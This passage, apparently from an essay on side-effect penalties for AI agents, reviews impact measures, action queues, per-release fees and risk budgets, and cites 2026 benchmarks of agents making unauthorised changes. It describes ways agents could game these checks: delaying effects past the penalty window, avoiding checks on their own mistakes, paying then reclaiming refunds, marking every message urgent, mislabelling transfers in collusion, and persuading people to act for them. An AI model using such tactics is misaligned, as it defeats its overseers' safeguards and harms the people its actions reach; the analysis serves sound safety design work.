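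Tool-using agents already cope poorly with smaller surprises. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports that agents trained on examples and agents trained by trial and error both had trouble adapting to shifting conditions in a sandbox.

### Seven traits of a side effect

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace side effects to gaps in what the agent's model and objective cover. A self-driving car that speeds through a puddle is saving time, as its designers intended, but its model leaves out the pedestrian it soaks. They classify side effects by seven traits. The broken vase and the email that cost Ruiz her job compare like this:

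| Trait | Possible values | Broken vase | Email to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Mild | Serious for one person |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Common on that route | Rare |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
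| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | Full | Unobserved |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it |

The review also lists which kinds of side effects ten methods can handle. Eight assume that side effects are deterministic. The other two, relative reachability and a later method based on future tasks, allow random side effects but require that the agent can observe them. So the email violates at least one assumption of each method. These labels are the reviewers' judgement and may be generous. For example, they mark attainable utility as working whether or not the agent can observe the side effects, but they also write that it assumes the agent's description of the state is good enough to calculate the change.

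An agent may also see an effect without recognising it as unwanted. A robot may see the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. People can tell it, but their feedback is harder to use when the agent doesn't know the state. Suppose an agent retries a payment after each of 20 identical timeouts, and 10 customers complain about a double charge. The agent had the same belief every time, so it learns that the same action, in what looks to it like the same situation, is both fine and harmful. How cautious it becomes depends on how its designer combines the conflicting feedback, and Saisubramanian and colleagues leave open how to do that.

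### The list and the weights

Relative reachability averages over all states, so computing it requires a list of them. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built test worlds where dots on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent adds and removes dots to complete certain patterns, ideally without wrecking others. Some levels contain "spawners" that keep creating dots at random. In those levels, nearly every state the agent visits is unique, so a list of states is of little use.

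This can shrink the penalty almost to zero. Suppose 50 cells flicker at random between alive and dead, and the agent permanently destroys a pattern elsewhere on the board. It can no longer reach any state that includes the pattern. But each exact arrangement of the 50 cells has only a 1 in 2^50 chance of occurring at a given step. With γ = 0.99, the reachability of such a state was only about 10^−13 before the loss, so losing it adds almost nothing to the penalty. With γ = 1, the loss would count in full, but only because the formula would treat arrangements that take about a quadrillion steps to appear as fully reachable.

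The designer could tell the agent to ignore the flickering cells, which amounts to deciding which differences matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest doing this by giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. The weights then largely determine the penalty. For the agent with one file and one message, sending the message has a penalty of 0.5 if all four states have equal weights, 0.98 if each of the two "unsent" states has a weight of 0.49, and 0.02 if each has a weight of 0.01. This is useful for penalizing an accusation more heavily than a birthday greeting. But people can only give weights to states they have thought of, and nobody would have listed "Holt knows about Ruiz's new practice".

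### Every action changes everything

Arbital's *Low impact*, a reference page on AI alignment, points out that even a twitch of the thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. Tiny effects can also grow. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) note that lifting a finger may alter the weather and delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. An email that keeps someone at their desk for another minute could have the same result.

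If a penalty counts every change an action causes in the outside world, every action gets roughly the maximum penalty. Suppose every action has a penalty of 100, doing nothing has none, and the task is worth 10 points. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the weight to 0.05, the agent acts, but a harmless email and a ruinous one both lose it 5 points, so the penalty doesn't affect which one it sends. Lindner and colleagues expect the pressure towards inaction to be worse for agents that predict the consequences of their actions well. The problem may therefore not appear in training. Arbital warns that a penalty could seem to work while the agent has a crude model with few causal links, then stop working once the model improves.

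Overman and Bayati adjust the weight while the agent is running, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This may solve the tuning problem where someone can tell which outcomes were undesirable, but it would do little for harm that nobody reports.

### Averaging before or after measuring the change

Suppose an agent writes to a supplier to ask for better terms. The reply is equally likely to raise or lower the agent's prospects by 1, where "prospects" means its attainable utility for some goal. If it doesn't write, they stay the same. The designer can average first and then measure the change, or measure the change in each case and then average:

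- absolute change in the expected value: |½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1)| = 0
- expected absolute change: ½ × |+1| + ½ × |−1| = 1

Turner's attainable-utility penalty on histories is of the first kind. Arbital describes penalties of the second kind, which use the expected distance between the two outcomes, and so do Naiff and Goel.

An example in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) favours measuring the change in expected value over the expected absolute change. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because any number of small things could have swung the election. Beforehand, Alice's chances were about even with either breakfast, so the expected value doesn't change. If a win for Alice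 counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected absolute change could be as large as 1, which would happen if the other breakfast would always have produced the other winner.

But the first penalty treats a balanced gamble with someone else's prospects in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI, which distinguishes the two cases:

| Action | Change in expected value | Expected absolute change | Largest change in any outcome's probability |
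|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to the supplier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Serving apricots | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleting the only copy of an archive worth 1 point | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Writing to the supplier lowers the probability that prospects stay the same from 1 to 0. The apricots leave each candidate's chance at one half. Of the three approaches, comparing probabilities seems the most sensible for unpredictable effects.

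The penalty also depends on when it is calculated. Suppose the supplier's reply is already in the inbox, unread. Reading it won't change the supplier's decision, but it will move the agent's estimate of its prospects up or down by 1. If the designer penalizes the expected absolute change at this point, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for reading the reply and none for leaving it unread, so it has a reason to stop checking its mail. It would also avoid checking whether a payment went through after a timeout, because either answer would move its estimate sharply.

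Turner's 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, avoids this by updating the baseline as the agent learns more. In one example, an agent thinks it will probably stay on, then sees a person getting ready to switch it off. From then on, its baseline is a world in which it gets switched off, so resisting would incur a penalty. Likewise, bad news from the supplier would become part of the baseline. The drawback is that news of real damage does too. If the reply says that the agent's earlier email got someone dismissed, the agent incurs no penalty beyond the one it expected when it sent the email.

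### Counting only what the agent can predict

The breakfast example suggests that a penalty should cover only predictable effects, and Naiff and Goel argue that this is what people usually mean by side effects. Arbital objects that such a rule might permit an agent to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt.

Suppose an agent publishes a post that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The post has 10,000 readers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of following the advice. The agent can't predict which readers will become ill, and a penalty based on the largest change for any one reader would be 0.001. But the agent can predict that about 10 people will take the wrong dose. The designer can therefore answer the objection, but only if the penalty counts total effects as well as effects on individuals.

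An agent that could have known more is harder to deal with. If it checks the dose and finds the mistake, publishing the post becomes a predictable harm with a large penalty, whereas the penalty is small if it doesn't check, so the rule discourages checking. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could gain by changing its own model so that it believes its impact is low. The operator could use the best available forecast instead of the agent's own. This would help with medicines, where evidence exists, but less with a stranger's feelings about an email.

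### A world that nobody can run twice

Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects in SafeLife by running the same level with and without the agent. After the agent finishes, they let both boards continue for 1,000 steps and record how often each kind of cell appears in each place. The score is the amount of rearranging needed to turn one average board into the other. Even two runs without an agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, because 1,000 steps is only a sample. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 steps.

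Nobody can rerun a city to see what would have happened without the agent's email, but a simulator might predict it, and simulators are improving. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and command-line terminals. All seven are software or ways of using it, and simulating them is different from predicting how a customer will react to a message. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict the results of an agent's work without running it, and warns that the predictions can be wrong. Errors matter even more for a penalty, because it depends on the difference between two predictions. If each may be off by 5 points, the simulator can't reliably detect an effect of 1 point.

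An operator with many similar cases could run a trial instead. Suppose an agent sends payment reminders to a random half of the customers with late bills, and half of each group pays within a week, so the average effect is zero. The result would be the same whether the reminders changed nothing or prompted half the customers to pay and offended the other half into refusing. The expected absolute change is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Trials can estimate changes in averages and probabilities, at least for outcomes that somebody records, but they can't determine the expected absolute change, because it depends on what the same customer would have done both with and without a reminder.

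The designer also has to decide what "without the agent" means. Suppose an agent pays a café's electricity bill every month, and the owner has stopped checking her bills because of it. If the agent does nothing on the due date, the café gets a late fee and may eventually lose its power, so paying the bill has a large effect compared with doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use a different baseline, a world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. In that world the owner would have kept paying the bill herself, so the agent's payment changes almost nothing. This baseline seems a fairer way to judge an agent that people have come to rely on, but it gets harder to estimate every year, since nobody knows how the owner would have run the café without the agent.

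Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that side-effect penalties can fail when two agents act as each other's backup. If either would have sent a damaging email had the other not done so, each can calculate that its own action made no difference. Both then get a penalty of zero, even though nobody else would have sent the email.

### How far ahead to look

If a penalty covers only a fixed period, an agent can avoid it by delaying an effect until the period ends. *Towards a New Impact Measure* calls this "impact shunting" and lists it among the ways an agent could cheat.

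A penalty that covers a longer period also includes effects that hardly anyone cares about. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument, in which an AI's actions unbalance the Earth very slightly, which significantly shifts the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the penalty measures how much mass has moved, killing everyone on Earth adds only a trivial amount compared with that shift.

Discounting makes the orbits negligible, but it also shrinks the penalty for delayed harm to people. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, an agent that can postpone the harm by a year avoids 97% of the penalty without preventing any of the harm. A factor of 0.9999 keeps 96% of the penalty after a year and still makes the orbits negligible. However, the designer then has to predict other people's behaviour years ahead, and the agent's influence gets harder to separate from everything else that happens.

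Looking ahead also requires an assumption about what the agent will do next. Rollouts usually assume that it does nothing, and Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent could jump but couldn't plan its landing. Similarly, if an agent reserves a hall and has to confirm the next day, it never confirms in the rollout, and the owner turns away other customers needlessly. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. For an assistant with no end date, that means simulating everything else it will ever do, which may make the effect of one email hard to isolate.

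### Describing the world more coarsely

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world with millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all the measurements match, so the positions of individual atoms no longer matter. The penalty is

R = the largest value, over all combinations of measurements, of |P(combination if the AI is on) − P(combination if it is off)|

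In "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences", Armstrong and Levinstein propose judging an AI's impact by its effect on many measurements of the world, such as the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. That is a reasonable aim for an AI that might take over the world, but an assistant can get a lawyer fired without affecting measurements like these.

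The formula also works poorly with many measurements. Suppose there are 1,000 independent measurements, each equally likely to be high or low, and an AI raises the chance of "high" to 90% for every one, a huge change. The most likely combination, with all 1,000 high, still has a probability of only 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, so the penalty is practically zero. Comparing each measurement separately would give a change of 0.4 for every one. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other ways of measuring the difference, and this example suggests that the choice matters a great deal.

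Lindner and colleagues raise two further problems. Small disturbances can still show up in coarse measurements, as happens with the weather, and an advanced agent may replace its designer's description with a more detailed one. They also show how a coarse measure can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. For example, an AI running a chemical plant might be penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would then pick the reaction with the least waste, even if most of that waste is toxic and another reaction would release more waste that is harmless.

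The tool labels of Kovalenko and Redchych, which also declare the resources each tool reads and writes, are a coarse description that agents could use today. They distinguish looking up an address from sending an email, but they would not distinguish one email sent jointly to three lawyers from a private email to each if both use the same tool.

### Choosing the goals

Auxiliary goals do not require a complete list of states, and there is some evidence that they work in unpredictable worlds. Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility on four SafeLife tasks and found that preserving the agent's ability to pursue one randomly generated goal prevented many side effects, with a modest loss in task performance. However, everything the agent could damage in SafeLife is on the board, so a random goal about the board has some chance of covering it.

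Random goals are less promising for an email agent. *Towards a New Impact Measure* accepts that near-term agents will need goals related to the things they should be careful about. For a factory robot, it suggests goals such as cleaning and stacking pallets. The equivalent for an email agent might be getting a reply from a particular supplier next month. That would discourage the agent from insulting the supplier, but it wouldn't protect anyone the agent never expects to deal with.

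*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out tasks it might get later. It leaves to future work how to choose those tasks, perhaps with human feedback, and how to avoid interference when the world is random. People could probably supply good goals for regular customers and suppliers. For Ruiz, the relevant goal would have been keeping her new practice secret from Holt, and only she and anyone she had told could have supplied it.

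## What can be charged for when consequences cannot be seen?

The shop owner's assistant could not have predicted what its email would do to Ruiz, but its operator could see when the email went out and to which three addresses. Every external effect begins with a release like this. A designer can therefore penalize the release instead of trying to measure its consequences, either by holding outgoing actions until the whole task has passed a check or by applying a penalty to each one.

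*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a reason to intervene at this point. If the user changes the instructions after an agent has taken an action that it can compensate for but not undo, no algorithm can avoid the overhead of compensating for it. Only better tools or leaving the irreversible steps until later can reduce that overhead.

### Holding actions in a queue

*Cordon*, from June 2026, describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one unit. Suppose an agent is investigating an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and prepares a message for a chat channel. Cordon handles this in three steps:

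1. *Prepare.* Cordon writes the note to a private copy of the agent's files, which the agent can go on working from. It puts the chat message in an outbox, along with its destination and a record of the earlier results it draws on.
2. *Validate.* Cordon examines the file changes, the waiting message and the links between them together. Here the links run from the log to the summary and from the summary to the message. Cordon compares all this with the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy.
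3. *Commit or abort.* If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes real and releases the message. If it fails, Cordon discards both. If the message needs a person's approval, it stays in the outbox, and the approval covers only that action, that destination and a limited time.

Each of the agent's steps looks reasonable by itself. A filter that scans only outgoing text could also miss the key if the summary had encoded it, but Cordon would still have the link back to the log.

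The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which they built themselves by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An unprotected agent completed the risky action in all 45. Adapters that imitated the existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 in time.

This is decent evidence that the mechanism works, but weak evidence about how it compares with other products, since the same team wrote Cordon, the workflows and the imitations of those products. Three of the five kinds of risk are changes to local files, such as mass deletions. Only 18 of the 45 workflows involve information leaving the sandbox, and the danger in those is that a secret leaks rather than that a recipient is upset.

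The cost depended on what happened to the approval requests:

| Response to approval requests | Mean time per task | Approval requests in 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 0 |
| Approve all | 31.4 seconds | 45 |
| Approve some | 31.1 seconds | 40 |
| Reject all | 23.6 seconds | 36 |

The headline figure is that Cordon made tasks about 25 to 28% faster, but this excludes the time spent waiting for approval. With the waiting included, tasks took 22 to 23% longer, except when every request was refused and the agent stopped earlier. The two sets of figures imply that an approval took roughly 12 seconds, which isn't long to read a message and think about who might mind it. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the success rate stayed about the same with Cordon.

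*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back only the actions it can't reverse. When an agent books a trip, the system makes the hotel, flight and car reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds back the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test of irreversible sends, it released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. The method depends on someone having labelled each tool correctly, and the system doesn't judge whether a message is a good idea.

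### A fee for each release

A fee lets the agent act immediately but reduces its reward. The operator can base the fee on what is visible at the time: the recipient, the amount of money involved, and how much of it a refund or other compensation could recover.

The closest published design is *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026), which prices each action at a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any compensation. The price comes out of a budget that many agents share, and the system blocks any action that would overdraw it. This is a cap rather than a deduction from reward, but the pricing problem is the same. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) also prices actions against a limited reserve, by comparing each one with a fixed cautious alternative such as handing the decision to a person. According to a theorem in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent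 Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an action that adds an irreversible, uncompensated risk of large loss always has a price above zero relative to its safe alternative. The theorem requires at least one of the models used for pricing to give that loss some probability, so somebody must have thought of it.

Suppose an operator invents these fees:

- 5 points for an email to a stranger, or 1 point if the recipient has written to the user before;
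- 1 point for a payment, plus 1 point for every $10 that the payer should expect not to get back.

A $500 payment with a 90% chance of a full refund has an expected loss of $50, so its fee is 6 points. To compare this with relative reachability, suppose that γ = 1 and that the state records whether each of 300 emails has been sent and whether the agent has paid the invoice.

| Release | Fee | Relative reachability penalty |
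|---|---|---|
| First email to a stranger | 5 | 0.5 |
| The next 299 emails to strangers | 1,495 | Just under 0.5 |
| $500 payment, 90% chance of a refund | 6 | 0.05 |
| $50,000 payment, 90% chance of a refund | 501 | 0.05 |

Relative reachability ranks the first email as slightly worse than the next 299 combined. Any flat penalty per email above zero reverses that ranking. Relative reachability also can't distinguish the two payments, because the state records only whether the invoice is paid.

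The methods also disagree about the first email and the $500 payment, but this should carry little weight because it depends on the penalty rate. If the operator set the penalty at 1 point per $100 of expected loss, the payment's penalty would be 1.5 points and both methods would rank it below the email.

A fixed penalty per email doesn't by itself limit how many the agent sends. If each email earns 10 points and the penalty is 5, the agent gains 5 points per email and sends all 300. The operator could instead raise the penalty by 1 point after each email to a stranger that day. The agent would then send only five, because it would gain nothing from a sixth.

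If the $500 is returned, the operator could give back 5 of the 6 points, so that the agent has a reason to correct a mistaken payment. But the operator would also have to cancel the agent's reward for paying the invoice. Otherwise the agent could gain reward by paying and then asking for the money back, which is a form of offsetting.

### Getting the price wrong

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the shared budget in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. With only individual limits, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, and its exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the tolerance. The shared budget prevented this in every run. It allowed all the routine purchases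 before the rush, but only 14% of those during it.

These results assume correct prices. When the prices were halved, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. When they were quadrupled, the agents carried out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, measured by value. Prices that are too low are harder to notice than prices that are too high, because work doesn't visibly stop and nothing seems wrong until the losses arrive.

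An operator can eventually correct the penalties for payments by looking at how much money came back. Emails leave no such record. If an operator sets a penalty of 5 points for an email that typically causes its recipients 50 points' worth of annoyance, the operator may never find out that the penalty is too low.

### A kind email and a cruel one

Under the fees above, an agent is charged 5 points whether it sends a stranger a thank-you note or a false accusation. This defect is serious but predictable, because the fee depends on what the operator can observe without interpreting the message.

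A reviewer reading the queue could stop the accusation. The email to the three lawyers would be harder to catch, because it was a polite request for quotes and the reviewer would have to notice the address field and question it.

Operators can also check whether the user authorised a release, which doesn't require predicting how anyone will react. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs across 11 models, agents made a change the user had not authorised, and about half of those changes were visible to outsiders. Many came from ambiguous requests. For example, when a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" and there are two, the test counts any action before a clarifying question as unauthorised. On tasks without such ambiguity, agents made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs.

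An extra penalty for unauthorised releases therefore seems worthwhile. It would not have helped Ruiz, because the shop owner had asked for those quotes, and the researchers say explicitly that their test measures authorisation, not harm.

### Negotiations and delays

An agent negotiating a price has to send its first offer before it can learn the supplier's answer, and everything it writes later depends on that answer. An agent using the queue designed by Mohammadi and colleagues learns that its message is waiting. That is enough for a confirmation email, but an agent can't bargain with a supplier who hasn't received its offer. The operator has to release each round separately, so each check covers only the conversation so far, and ten concessions that each look reasonable could add up to a bad deal.

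A person could approve limits in advance, such as one supplier, one week and no more than $500, and the agent could then send messages within those limits immediately. A penalty is also easier to use here than a queue. Six messages to a known supplier would add 6 points to the penalty, and none of them would have to wait.

Holding an action can hurt people too. If a bakery's agent discovers that a cake contains nuts that are not on the label, a customer may eat it while the warning waits for approval. In a simulation of five customer-service requests, Chen therefore counts a wrongly refused request as a loss, and argues that the safest-looking design would otherwise be to block everything. The table shows what happened as the reserve grew:

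| Reserve | Weighted share of actions released | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The loss rises with every increase in the reserve, so blocking most actions scored best even with refusals counted. This suggests that the simulation penalised refusals too little. For the bakery, the penalty for delay would have to be large, and somebody would have to recognise the warning as urgent. The operator could let the agent mark urgent messages to skip the queue, but the agent would then have a reason to mark every message urgent.

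### Channels that carry no fee

The same problem arises whenever one route to the outside is penalized less than another. In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the agent must move a meeting whose guests include external partners, and the trap is that rescheduling can send them unrequested invitations. If the operator penalized only calls to the email tool, those invitations would carry no penalty.

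Both pricing designs include partial remedies. Chen's prices a refund split into five smaller ones as a single refund. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's, software that the agent can't alter labels each action by type and gives any action it doesn't recognise the highest price that might apply. The labels still have to be right. When colluding agents in the simulation got final transfers labelled as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

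Effects that an agent has through other people are harder to penalize. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues) points out that an agent barred from some action could email a person and persuade them to take it instead. The penalty would cover the email but not what the person does next. An operator probably shouldn't penalize the agent for asking its own user to send something, because asking the user is usually the cautious choice. The agent can then still reach other people through its user without penalty, although the user at least sees what it asks them to send.

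### Review by a person

Several of these replies rely on human approval, which is a limited resource. The 45 risky tasks used to test *Cordon* produced nearly one approval request per task. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many actions quickly can't give each one much thought, and that approval may become a "rubber stamp". They wrote when GPT-4 was current, and agents that do more work per hour have probably made the problem worse since.

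An operator could use the penalty to decide which actions a person reviews. If only batches above 50 points need approval, a reviewer sees the plan to email 300 strangers and can reject the whole batch. A message with a single false accusation carries a penalty of 5 points, so it is sent without review. The reviewer could also read a random one in 20 of the messages below the threshold. That would miss 95% of the false accusations, but it would give the operator some idea of how common they are and whether 5 points is far too low.

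### Testing the charge

An operator can't compare the penalty with the harm to real recipients, because the operator can't observe that harm. If they could, the penalty could be based on it directly. The comparison is possible in a simulation. A designer could extend the hidden ledger in LIMBO, Li's test environment, to record what each simulated recipient gains or loses.

Each task should have two versions that look the same to the agent until after the release. In one, Holt is Ruiz's employer, and she loses her job because of the shared email. In the other, they have never met, and sharing the email does only good. The designer then counts as errors both the harmful releases that went ahead and the useful ones that the fee or the queue prevented.

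Suppose there are 100 such pairs and the agent can only send the shared email or withhold it. Since it sees the same thing in both worlds, it sends with the same probability p in both. On average, it sends 100p harmful emails and withholds 100(1 − p) useful ones, which adds up to 100 errors whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty only trades one kind of error for the other. If the total is clearly below 100, something in the simulation probably reveals which world the agent is in.

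The agent can do better only if it has a third choice that works in both worlds, such as writing to each lawyer separately. The test should include such choices and measure whether the penalty leads the agent to them. The hypothetical penalties would fail this test because they are 5 points for one shared email and 15 for three separate ones, which would push the agent towards the shared thread that got Ruiz dismissed. Applying the penalty per recipient instead of per message would make it 15 points for both options, so the agent would need another reason to prefer separate emails.

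Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, show why both kinds of error matter. They studied actions on shared infrastructure, such as putting a new copy of some data into use, when another program changes something just before the agent's action takes effect. In the harmful version the copy has failed its validation. In the harmless version only an audit number has changed. The researchers compared three checks at the moment of release:

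| When the check blocks the action | Unsafe changes in 3,520 trials | Harmless cases blocked, out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| If anything in the system has changed | 0 | 100% |
| If this record has changed | 0 | 80% |
| If a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0 | 0% |

A test that counted only harms would have rated the three checks as equally good. The last one is clearly the best here, but it depends on its list, and all five hazards tried from outside the list got past it. For a queue, this means someone has to check a waiting action again just before its release, against conditions written in advance. Unlike an email agent, these checks could also read the record they were protecting.

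Reporting the two counts separately is better than combining them into one score, because a combined score requires deciding how many blocked emails are as bad as one ruined career. Reporting how much of the task got done also helps. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

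The designer should also set the penalties in one group of simulated worlds and test them in another where hidden harms are more or less common. Otherwise the test shows only whether the penalty matches the designer's guess about how often emails hurt people. Setting penalties at half the right level broke Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget in about a third of runs, and a guess about how strangers feel could easily be further off.
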